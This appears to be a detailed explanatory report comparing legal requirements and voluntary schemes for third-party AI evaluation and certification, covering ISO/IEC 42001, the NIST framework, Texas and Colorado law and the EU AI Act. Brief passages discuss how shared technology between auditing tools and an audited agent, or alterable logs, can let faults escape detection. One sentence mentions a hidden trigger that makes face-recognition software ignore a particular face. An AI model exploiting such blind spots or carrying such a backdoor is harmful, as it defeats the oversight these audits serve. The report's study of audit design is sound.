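# Third-party AI evaluation and certification: legal requirements and voluntary standards compared

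## What evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation mean

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing or review of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by a body that neither made the system nor is buying it. Some governments now require AI developers, or businesses that use AI, to undergo such a review. Other companies arrange one voluntarily, often to reassure customers or investors. The practice is new in AI, but outside bodies have long checked toys, electrical goods, aircraft and company accounts, and much of the vocabulary of AI evaluation comes from those fields.

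People in AI often use the terms evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation loosely, though they have fairly exact meanings elsewhere. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) narrowed 4,259 documents on AI auditing to the 58 that dealt with how AI components fit together into larger systems. Even in that group, they found ambiguous terminology and little agreement on how to structure an audit. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a new auditing method instead of applying an existing one. They also note that practices labelled "AI audits" often lack the independent oversight that aviation auditors take for granted.

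The standard reference for the exact meanings of these terms is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its umbrella term, conformity assessment, covers any demonstration that something meets stated requirements, whoever carries it out.

### Who does the checking

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a hospital group is thinking of buying it. Both worry that the tool places women below equally qualified men.

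If the software company's own engineers test for this, or an outside consultant does so on the company's behalf and under its control, the test is a first-party assessment. If the hospital group runs the tool on its own past applicants before signing the contract, that is a second-party assessment, because the group has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessment comes from someone independent of the software company who has no use for the tool, such as a testing laboratory. These assessors might all use the same CVs and statistics, but they differ in what they stand to gain from a particular answer.

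Some cases are harder to classify. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users, whereas *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats a US Food and Drug Administration review of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit. This disagreement matters less than how the definitions treat payment. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority and do not mention fees, so the laboratory can still count as a third party if the software company chooses and pays it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the EU, reserves the term "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer, which would exclude the laboratory.

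Raji and colleagues note that usage is split on this point and recommend looking at each audit scheme's arrangements. That seems the better course, partly because the strict definition would exclude most commercial certification, where the certifier works under contract to the firm it certifies. The broad definition works well enough for comparing laws, as long as readers don't take "third-party" to mean "disinterested".

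### Measuring, auditing, certifying, accrediting

An evaluation is a measurement, without a judgement on whether the result is acceptable. For example, the laboratory feeds several thousand CVs into the hiring tool and finds that women reach the shortlist at 70% of the rate of men with the same qualifications. The nearest ISO/IEC term is testing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that testing includes no statement that the object meets any requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. It distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure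 for the computing power it used in training.

Somebody has to set the criteria for an audit before the auditor starts. The auditor then gathers evidence, which may include test results, records and interviews, and judges how far the tool or the company meets the criteria. The hiring tool fails if women must reach the shortlist at no less than 80% of the men's rate, but passes on the same evidence if the threshold is 65%. The word "audit" also doesn't indicate how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

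Certification is a third party's written statement that the object meets the requirements. When the maker issues the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. A certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it, typically after repeat checks called surveillance. A product certificate would cover the hiring tool, while a management-system certificate covers how the software company operates. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, are management-system certificates, so they don't establish that a particular model is safe.

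An accreditation body assesses a laboratory or certifier and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent at specific tasks. The accreditation body's own authority may come from a government, from contracts or simply from acceptance in the market. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard ISO/IEC 17011, and that staff of similar bodies may assess them as peers.

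Any of these activities can happen without the others. The laboratory can publish its 70% figure and do nothing more. An auditor can report to the software company's board without issuing a certificate, because the tool failed or because nobody asked for one. A certifier without accreditation can still issue certificates unless a law or the scheme's rules forbid it, but the hospital group must then judge the certifier's competence unaided. An accredited laboratory may be accredited for a different kind of testing, so it is worth checking the scope of its accreditation before relying on it. Audits of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have developed faster than accreditation for the auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme for them, along with a separate "auditor of auditors" modelled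 on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

### Compliance and adequacy

Several developers of frontier models publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks such as AI help with biological weapons. An outside examiner can conduct a compliance audit, which checks whether the company did what the framework or the law requires, or an adequacy assessment, which judges whether meeting those requirements is enough to control the risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and limits its proposal to compliance.

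A developer can keep every promise in its framework, and so pass a compliance audit, but still fail an adequacy assessment. Suppose the framework's main promise is to test each new model on handling dangerous pathogens before release, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 90%. The company runs the test on time, the model scores 85%, and the company releases it with no extra safeguards. The auditor finds that the company complied. An adequacy assessor then shows the test to biologists, who conclude that a model scoring 60% could already give a novice real help. The assessor also finds that the framework doesn't address theft of the model, and fails the developer. Conversely, a company with excellent safeguards may fail a compliance audit because it missed a reporting deadline that it set for itself.

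*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how wide the gap might be in practice. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most hedged significant actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The criteria were demanding, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the scores reflect written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Companies may also have revised their frameworks since. Even so, passing a compliance audit against a framework of that quality would prove rather little.

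Compliance audits also give developers an incentive to promise little and to use vague terms, if they are judged only on compliance. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept a vague commitment.

An adequacy assessment removes that incentive, but somebody then has to decide how safe is safe enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, separates the two kinds of review. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers of such models would have to hire a third party every year to audit compliance with their own frameworks. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organization (IVO), meaning an evaluator licensed by the government, would also assess adequacy. Mitigation would count as adequate if it were good enough for a model's anticipated benefits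 to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about that, but not about whether a company ran a test on time.

### Voluntary standards and how laws use them

The criteria for an audit often come from a voluntary standard. Carnahan and Phelps quote a formal definition of a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. National standards bodies help draft ISO and IEC standards through technical committees, as do other governmental and non-governmental organisations. In AI, people also use the word "standard" for documents produced in other ways, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which the government agency NIST publishes, or a safety framework that a frontier developer writes alone.

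Standards can specify performance or design. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material, while a design standard might require copper of a given gauge. For the hiring tool, a minimum shortlisting rate for women would be a performance standard, and a rule about which data the company may train on would be closer to a design standard.

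Standards New Zealand's short official guide, *Regulations and standards*, explains that no standard is compulsory by itself. Legislators give a standard legal force, and the degree can vary widely.

A law can set a broad duty and presume that any product meeting a named standard fulfils it. A maker may choose not to follow the standard but then has to show in another way that its product satisfies the law, which can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid. The EU's AI Act works this way with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

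Legislators can instead offer a safe harbour or a defence, which a company can invoke if it is accused of breaking the law. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes a Texas law, in effect since January 2026, under which a company may escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The clause the firm quotes ends with "an internal review process", so it could be read more narrowly to require that the company also discovered the violation through its own review.

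A legislature can remove this kind of protection, as Colorado's did. Under the state's original AI Act, businesses using AI for consequential decisions owed consumers reasonable care, and they could demonstrate it with a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The replacement law eliminates both the duty of care and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The NIST framework did not change, but it lost its legal value in Colorado because the duty it helped companies meet no longer existed.

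A regulator or legislature can also make the standard mandatory in the rules. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories to test workplace products and requires them to comply with ISO/IEC 17025 (on testing laboratories), ISO/IEC 17065 (on product certifiers) and its own policies.

The loosest option is an instruction to take accepted practice into account. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices into their frameworks, and would require the regulator to consider relevant practices when setting minimum requirements for assessments. Those provisions name no particular standard, so much would depend on which explanations the regulator accepted.

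None of these techniques by itself requires an outside examiner. Unless the law provides otherwise, a company may be able to claim a presumption or a safe harbour based on its own assessment. Lawmakers can also require outside testing against rules that they or a regulator wrote, as the US does for children's products.

### Questions to put to every scheme

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems across industries by five design features, and Homewood and colleagues organised their proposal around six practical questions. The two lists overlap heavily. Between them they suggest what to ask of any law or voluntary scheme for evaluating AI:

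- Who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, and who approves it as fit for the work? Raji and colleagues point to auditors in other fields whom selection or payment by the audited company had compromised.
- What may the evaluator see? The range runs from organisation charts and public documents, through internal reports and staff interviews, to codebases and monitoring systems.
- What does it judge? The object may be one model, one product or the whole company, and the question may be compliance or adequacy. It also matters who wrote the criteria.
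- What does the public learn? Homewood and colleagues list options from complete silence to a detailed report with follow-up actions; their "minimalist" version is a bare acknowledgement that a review took place. Publicity has its own hazards. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method while leaving unanswered the legal and ethical objections to how it had obtained its face data.
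- What follows from failure? A law may attach fines, the loss of a certificate or a ban on sale. Voluntary schemes tend to be gentler. Even in the "comprehensive" version that Homewood and colleagues suggest, a company that fails would delay only certain actions, and only until it complied in key areas.

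## ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Organisations can hire a certifier to check that they meet it. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop or sell it, so both the software company and the hospital group in the hiring example could apply for a certificate.

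The standard requires an "AI management system", the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. The software company's directors would have to adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for carrying it out. Staff would assess the hiring tool's risks, including those to applicants, and choose measures to reduce them. An annex lists 38 such measures, known as controls, on matters such as data governance, bias and suppliers, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The company may omit some, but it must record its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability". It then has to keep the system running, which includes auditing itself, reporting the results to senior management and correcting any problems.

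ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how far the women's shortlisting rate may fall below the men's. If the company decided that 70% was tolerable and gave its reasons, an auditor could challenge the reasoning but could not cite a threshold in the standard.

### From application to recertification

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, from quality to information security, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body uses to assess certifiers, sets out both in detail.

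The company tells the certifier which activities it wants the certificate to cover and whether a consultant helped to build the system. The certifier asks whether any relevant material, such as source code or raw data, is off limits. If the certifier judges that it can do an adequate audit without that material, it goes ahead without it. Otherwise the audit has to wait until the company grants access.

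The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documentation, learn how the system is supposed to work and judge whether the company is ready for a full examination. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether staff work that way. If the software company's policy promises a bias test before every release, the auditors might pick a few releases and ask for the test results. They see only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so.

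A missing test would be a "nonconformity". If it is major, the company must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. If the certifier cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The people who carried out the audit cannot decide whether to grant the certificate.

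A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and re-examines the whole system in the third year before renewing the certificate. Surveillance audits can be partial, but they always cover complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. This schedule suits factories better than AI developers, which may release several models between audits. The company must also report major changes to its management system without delay, but this only partly closes the gap because a new model doesn't necessarily change the system.

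If a company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend its certificate. A suspension seldom lasts more than six months. If the company still hasn't solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The company pays no fine and can keep selling its product.

### What the certificate covers

In April 2026 the Danish company Auditdata obtained a certificate that covers its use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, and in consulting and internal processes (Auditdata, 2026). The certificate refers to version 02 of the company's statement of applicability and sets 9 April 2027 as the deadline for the first surveillance audit. It also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

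ISO/IEC 42006 requires that last statement. The general rules also bar a company from putting the certification mark on a product or suggesting that the certifier has approved one. The auditors have not measured how accurate or safe any model is, so two companies with equally good paperwork could sell hiring tools of very different quality. The audit is also not a check of legal compliance, according to a note in the general rules. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard for the Act's product requirements.

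A product certifier may still use a certificate to avoid repeating work when assessing a product, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). The certifier would then need its own criteria for the product, such as a minimum shortlisting rate.

In the previous section's terms, the ISO/IEC 42001 audit is mainly a compliance audit. It is also partly an adequacy audit, because the auditors must verify that the company has identified the controls its risks call for. But they work from the company's own risk assessment and check whether the company met objectives it set for itself.

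### The chain of trust

A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to trust the certifier, and several layers of organisations exist to justify that trust. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), an international body, is at the top. On 1 January 2026 it replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt with certifiers, and a sister organisation for laboratories. A single arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work replaced the earlier two (IAF, 2026).

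National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does this for ISO/IEC 42001, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements. On 10 March 2026, the certifier BSI (2026) announced that ANAB had accredited it, in addition to the British and Dutch bodies. BSI can now audit and certify a software company in the United States under ANAB's accreditation. Bureau Veritas, another large certifier, has the equivalent accreditation from Italy's national body, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

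Each body examines only the one below it. ANAB judges whether BSI is competent but does not repeat BSI's audit of the software company, although its assessors may observe an audit. Some accreditation work is itself document review. On the Indian checklist, the certifier notes beside each clause where its manuals address it, and the assessors then mark "yes" or "no".

Accreditation bodies in different countries can recognise each other at two levels. According to IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), bodies that recognise each other only for management-system certification in general regard the resulting certificates as "equally reliable". Those that recognise each other for a particular standard, such as ISO 9001 on quality management, regard the certificates as "equivalent". Standards are added to the second level individually. For example, IAF (2025) recorded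 a ballot that added one on compliance management. Someone relying on a foreign AI certificate should therefore check that the accreditation body's recognition covers ISO/IEC 42001 specifically.

Regulators can use this chain. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) contains a model clause under which regulators would accept certificates only from certifiers accredited by a member of the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope".

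### Who may certify

ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports. In the intervening period, ISO/IEC 17021-1 already required certifiers to be competent and impartial, but it did not specify what an auditor needs to know about AI. Certificates from that period therefore deserve some extra scrutiny, though the website Tesseract Academy goes too far in describing them as having "no scheme behind them".

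The new standard requires auditors to have at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection and one year related to AI systems, plus 24 hours of training that covers these audits. They must also have taken part in either three management-system audits or ten days of such audits. The team as a whole must understand the technologies and the client's line of business, and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the relevant part of the management system. One year of AI-related experience is a modest requirement for judging an advanced developer. Until the end of 2027, team leaders can also substitute experience of three information-security audits for the three AI audits they would otherwise need.

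The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, whatever they are called. It may teach a public course if the material is generic. It may not subcontract the audit to another organisation. An annex governs how much time auditors must spend, which limits how far certifiers can compete by offering quick, cheap audits. Certifiers also need insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This applies to failures in managing AI, not to harm from a defective product.

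Under ISO/IEC 42006, the client still picks and pays the certifier, agrees the audit dates in advance and can object to individual auditors. Certifiers must show that financial pressure does not compromise them, but they depend on fees from the companies they assess. Accreditation also remains optional, as the standard's scope note describes the document only as a possible basis for accreditation or peer assessment.

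Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, identify two further gaps, which matter for AI agents that act with little supervision. They grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share technology, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. By their account, ISO/IEC 42006 deals only with control. An outside auditor paid by the client would get a 2 for control, but if the auditor relied on logs that the client could alter, the evidence would get at most a 1, and so would the audit.

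Auditors who use AI tools may miss faults if those tools share technology with the system being audited. Suppose the auditor's tool and the audited agent run on the same AI model, and a common flaw hides a certain fault from both 30% of the time. Otherwise, the tool misses the fault 20% of the time. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the fault goes undetected with probability γ + (1 − γ)q^k, where γ is the chance of the common flaw, q is the chance of an ordinary miss and k is the number of auditing tools. The fault goes undetected 44% of the time with one tool and about 31% of the time with three, and adding more similar tools cannot bring the figure below 30%. These percentages are only illustrative, and a human auditor who repeats the important checks by hand avoids much of the problem. However, ISO/IEC 42006 does not require auditors to use different technology from their clients, so a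 buyer could reasonably ask what the auditor uses.

### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar topics but offers no certification. NIST groups its suggestions under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the hiring tool, governing would include deciding who is responsible for bias, and mapping would include working out which applicants the tool could harm. Measuring would include running the CVs through the tool to get the 70% figure. The company would then manage the risk by fixing the tool, restricting its use or accepting the disparity.

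The NIST framework is voluntary guidance that lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST does not accredit anyone to audit against it. A company can hire a consultant to compare its practices with NIST's suggestions, but the resulting letter has only the consultant's authority. The framework's flexibility makes it easier for a small company to adopt in part, but also makes a claim to "follow the NIST framework" hard to check, since two companies can both say so truthfully and have few practices in common.

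Some companies use both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and a published crosswalk matches their provisions. Tesseract Academy points out that the crosswalk refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 instead of the published version, and counts no references in it to the controls in the standard's main annex. If that count is right, a company that has followed the NIST framework has a start on certification but can't use the crosswalk to identify which of the annex's 38 controls it has covered.

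### Texas and Colorado

US states have given these documents some legal weight without requiring a certificate. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bars companies from developing or deploying AI for purposes such as unlawful discrimination or inciting people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

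The Act protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, including feedback from others, adversarial testing, following a state agency's guidelines and an internal review process. The condition about following NIST's guidance or another recognised framework is attached to the internal review process. This placement supports the narrower reading of the clause, under which following the guidance helps only a company that also found the problem itself. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as a recognised framework, although the Act doesn't name it. A certificate would then be useful evidence, but a company could also try to prove compliance from its own files.

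Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further by naming ISO/IEC 42001, alongside the NIST framework, as a standard for the risk programmes it required of businesses that used high-risk AI for decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. A company also had a defence if it discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The Act also required regular impact assessments, but businesses could do these themselves, and it did not require anyone to hire an outside auditor.

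These provisions never took effect. Legislators postponed the Act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

Besides removing the duty of care and the defences, the new law drops the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that businesses must instead tell consumers when they use automated tools for important decisions, explain unfavourable outcomes, and offer data correction and meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. ISO/IEC 42001 might still help a company organise the necessary records, but the company gets no legal credit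 for meeting the standard.

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but the state's draft rules of 6 October keep the January date, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave it on 20 November. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, and *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) complained that the attorney general had offered only a non-binding promise to focus initially on "egregious and intentional violations".

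### Uptake and effects

Several AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) dates Anthropic's to January 2025 and also lists UiPath, an automation company, and Changi Airport. The training company AI CERTs adds Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft. IBM's certificate relates to its Granite models, according to Explore Agentic, a website on AI agents. The auditors certified how IBM manages those models rather than the models themselves, and a buyer would need to read the certificate to see which activities it covers.

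The number of certificates is much harder to establish. ISO (2025) counted 96,709 valid certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) in its survey for 2024, but did not list ISO/IEC 42001. Explore Agentic reports that the consulting firm BCG said in January 2026 that it had been among the first hundred organisations certified worldwide. In April 2026 the same website could name only ten certificate holders that it regarded as publicly verifiable. This indirect evidence suggests that few certificates existed at the start of 2026, though the number may have grown quickly since.

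Buyers cannot rely on public registers alone to check whether a certificate is valid. Johnston's *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (2025) describes an international database of certificates to which IAF's rules require certifiers to contribute. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce that requirement, and its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns German certifiers that voluntary uploads may even be unlawful. According to Tesseract Academy, users also cannot list the database's entries by certifier. A buyer can instead ask the certifier, which must confirm whether a given certificate is valid unless it has agreed to restrict that information for reasons such as security.

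No published study seems to have examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification changes what AI companies do. Comparing certified and uncertified companies would not settle the question, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification and measure outcomes such as serious incidents, or how often a company delays a release because of a failed test.

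The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 certification is that it rewards paperwork. A company can pass by writing a policy it knows it can keep and filing the minutes of required meetings, even if its hiring tool still ranks women below equally qualified men. The audit process partly supports this criticism, since auditors sample records and need not test a model. The more customers treat the certificate as proof of a good product, the less reason the company has to spend money on improving the product.

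Defenders can reply that the paperwork is useful beyond the audit. A company has to write down its risks, the controls it chose and its reasons for omitting others, and someone can later compare that record with what happened. Suppose a rejected applicant sues, and the company's statement of applicability excludes bias testing because "the tool does not affect individuals". Without the standard, that document might not exist, and then nobody could show who made the decision or why. Surveillance auditors can also check this year's work against last year's commitments.

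The reply is persuasive for people who can obtain the records, but few can. Certifiers must keep client information confidential unless the client or the law allows disclosure, and they give the audit report to the client, not the public. An accreditation body or a court may see the files, but a customer depends on what the company will share. The statement of applicability and the latest audit report are therefore more useful than the certificate to a customer with enough bargaining power to get them, and it makes sense to ask for them before signing a contract.

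## The EU AI Act: when a high-risk system needs an outside assessor

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system is sold or put into use in the EU. Most high-risk systems don't need a certificate from an outside body. For most uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, including hiring, credit scoring and exam grading, the company that develops the system (the "provider") does the assessment itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly handle biometric systems and products that other EU laws already require them to assess, such as many medical devices. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that don't involve notified bodies.

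None of these assessments is compulsory yet. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The law also rewrote part of Article 43, which sets the assessment procedure for each system, so many older descriptions of the Act are now wrong.

### The procedures in Article 43

A high-risk system must meet the same requirements whether its provider or an outside assessor checks it. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, give users adequate instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure.

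The simplest procedure is internal control, set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI, meets the Act's rules. It checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If the system passes these checks, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. It doesn't have to show the documentation to anyone outside the company unless an authority asks for it.

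Annex III lists the sensitive areas in eight points. According to the European Commission's official online copy of *Article 43*, systems in points 2 to 8 must follow the internal control procedure. Biometric systems, in point 1, may need a notified body to assess them under the procedure in Annex VII. The page still shows the old rules for regulated products, with a notice that the Omnibus has amended them.

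Section A of Annex I to the AI Act now lists eleven EU product laws, on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third-party assessment. The provider then follows the product law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added.

High-risk AI in a regulated product does not always need an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid one by following harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Official Journal text of the Omnibus, lets a manufacturer keep that option when it adds high-risk AI to a product, but only if it also follows harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

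### A hiring tool, a face-recognition system and a medical device

The hiring tool from the earlier sections ranks job applicants, so it falls under point 4 of Annex III, on employment. The software company must assess the tool itself, under the procedure called internal control, whether or not it follows a harmonised standard. Suppose its engineers again get the 70% shortlisting figure for women. The Act requires the company to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it sets no minimum rate, so the company decides whether it has done enough. When a notified body takes part in an assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking, so the hospital group can tell from a bare "CE" that the company assessed itself.

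The tool would not be high-risk if it did only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The company would still have to document that judgement and register the tool in an EU database. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants almost certainly profiles them. The Commission could extend notified-body assessment to the systems in points 2 to 8. It would have to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, and either the European Parliament or the Council could block the change.

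Suppose a security firm sells software that compares faces on a stadium's cameras with a list of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, which falls under point 1. The firm may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's "common specifications", that cover the requirements. If neither exists, or if the firm has applied only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. The firm might therefore need an outside assessor for one version of its software but not the next, because a standard appeared in between.

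Who does the assessment also depends on the buyer. A company supplying a private customer can choose any notified body designated for such systems. If the software is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place, and this would usually be the data protection regulator. No assessment can legalise a use that the Act bans, which includes most live facial recognition by police in public places. Software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as at a passport gate, is not remote identification and does not need this assessment.

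The third example is software that marks suspected tumours on lung scans for a radiologist. The EU's medical device law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk, and diagnostic software generally falls in class IIa or higher, which a notified body must assess. The software is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, and the body that assesses it as a medical device also checks the AI requirements. If it were in class I and the manufacturer could assess it alone, it would not be high-risk by this route.

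Some medical systems, such as emergency triage software, are also listed in Annex III, which on its own would make them subject to internal control. Under the Omnibus, they follow the product law's procedure instead.

Relying on product law leaves at least one odd gap. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that custom-made medical devices other than class III implants don't need third-party assessment, even in the higher-risk classes. AI that serves as a safety component in these devices therefore isn't high-risk under this route, so the manufacturer doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems either. The Omnibus did not close this gap.

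### What a notified body can demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the full outside assessment. The security firm submits its technical documentation and its quality management system documentation to a notified body, and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another one. The notified body assesses both sets of documentation.

The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant to its work, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the firm's tests, it must run adequate tests of its own. To get access to the trained model, including its parameters, it must first exhaust all other reasonable means of verification, show that they were insufficient and make a reasoned request. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies.

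This is much more demanding than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, where auditors don't have to test a model. An assessor of the face-recognition software could, for example, ask for error rates by skin colour, reject the firm's test set as too small and run a larger test. The restriction on model access may matter more for faults that don't show up in ordinary testing, such as a hidden trigger that makes the software ignore a particular face.

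If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. A provider could still apply to another notified body after a refusal, but Article 45 requires the bodies to inform one another of certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

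Under Article 44, certificates last up to four years for systems in Annex III and up to five for AI in regulated products, and the body can renew them after a reassessment. While a certificate is valid, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system, and during these audits it may visit the provider's premises and test the AI again. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and documented.

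If the system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. Providers can appeal the body's decision.

### How a body becomes a notified body

Each EU country must have a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. A testing company applies to the authority in its own country. An accreditation certificate makes the application easier but is not compulsory, because Article 29 of the Act lets the company supply other documentary evidence instead (European Union, 2024). If the authority approves the company, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it is not.

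Notified bodies are designated for particular kinds of AI. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these kinds, with separate entries for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Other codes describe the underlying technology, such as generative AI or systems that process images. A provider therefore has to check that the body it chooses is designated for its kind of system.

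Article 31 sets the conditions for designation. The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor the staff responsible for assessments may help design, develop, market or use such systems, and the body may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It also needs liability insurance, confidentiality rules, and permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant AI, its data and the law. It may subcontract work only with the provider's agreement, and it remains responsible for the result.

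Even so, in the ordinary procedure the provider still chooses the notified body and pays it.
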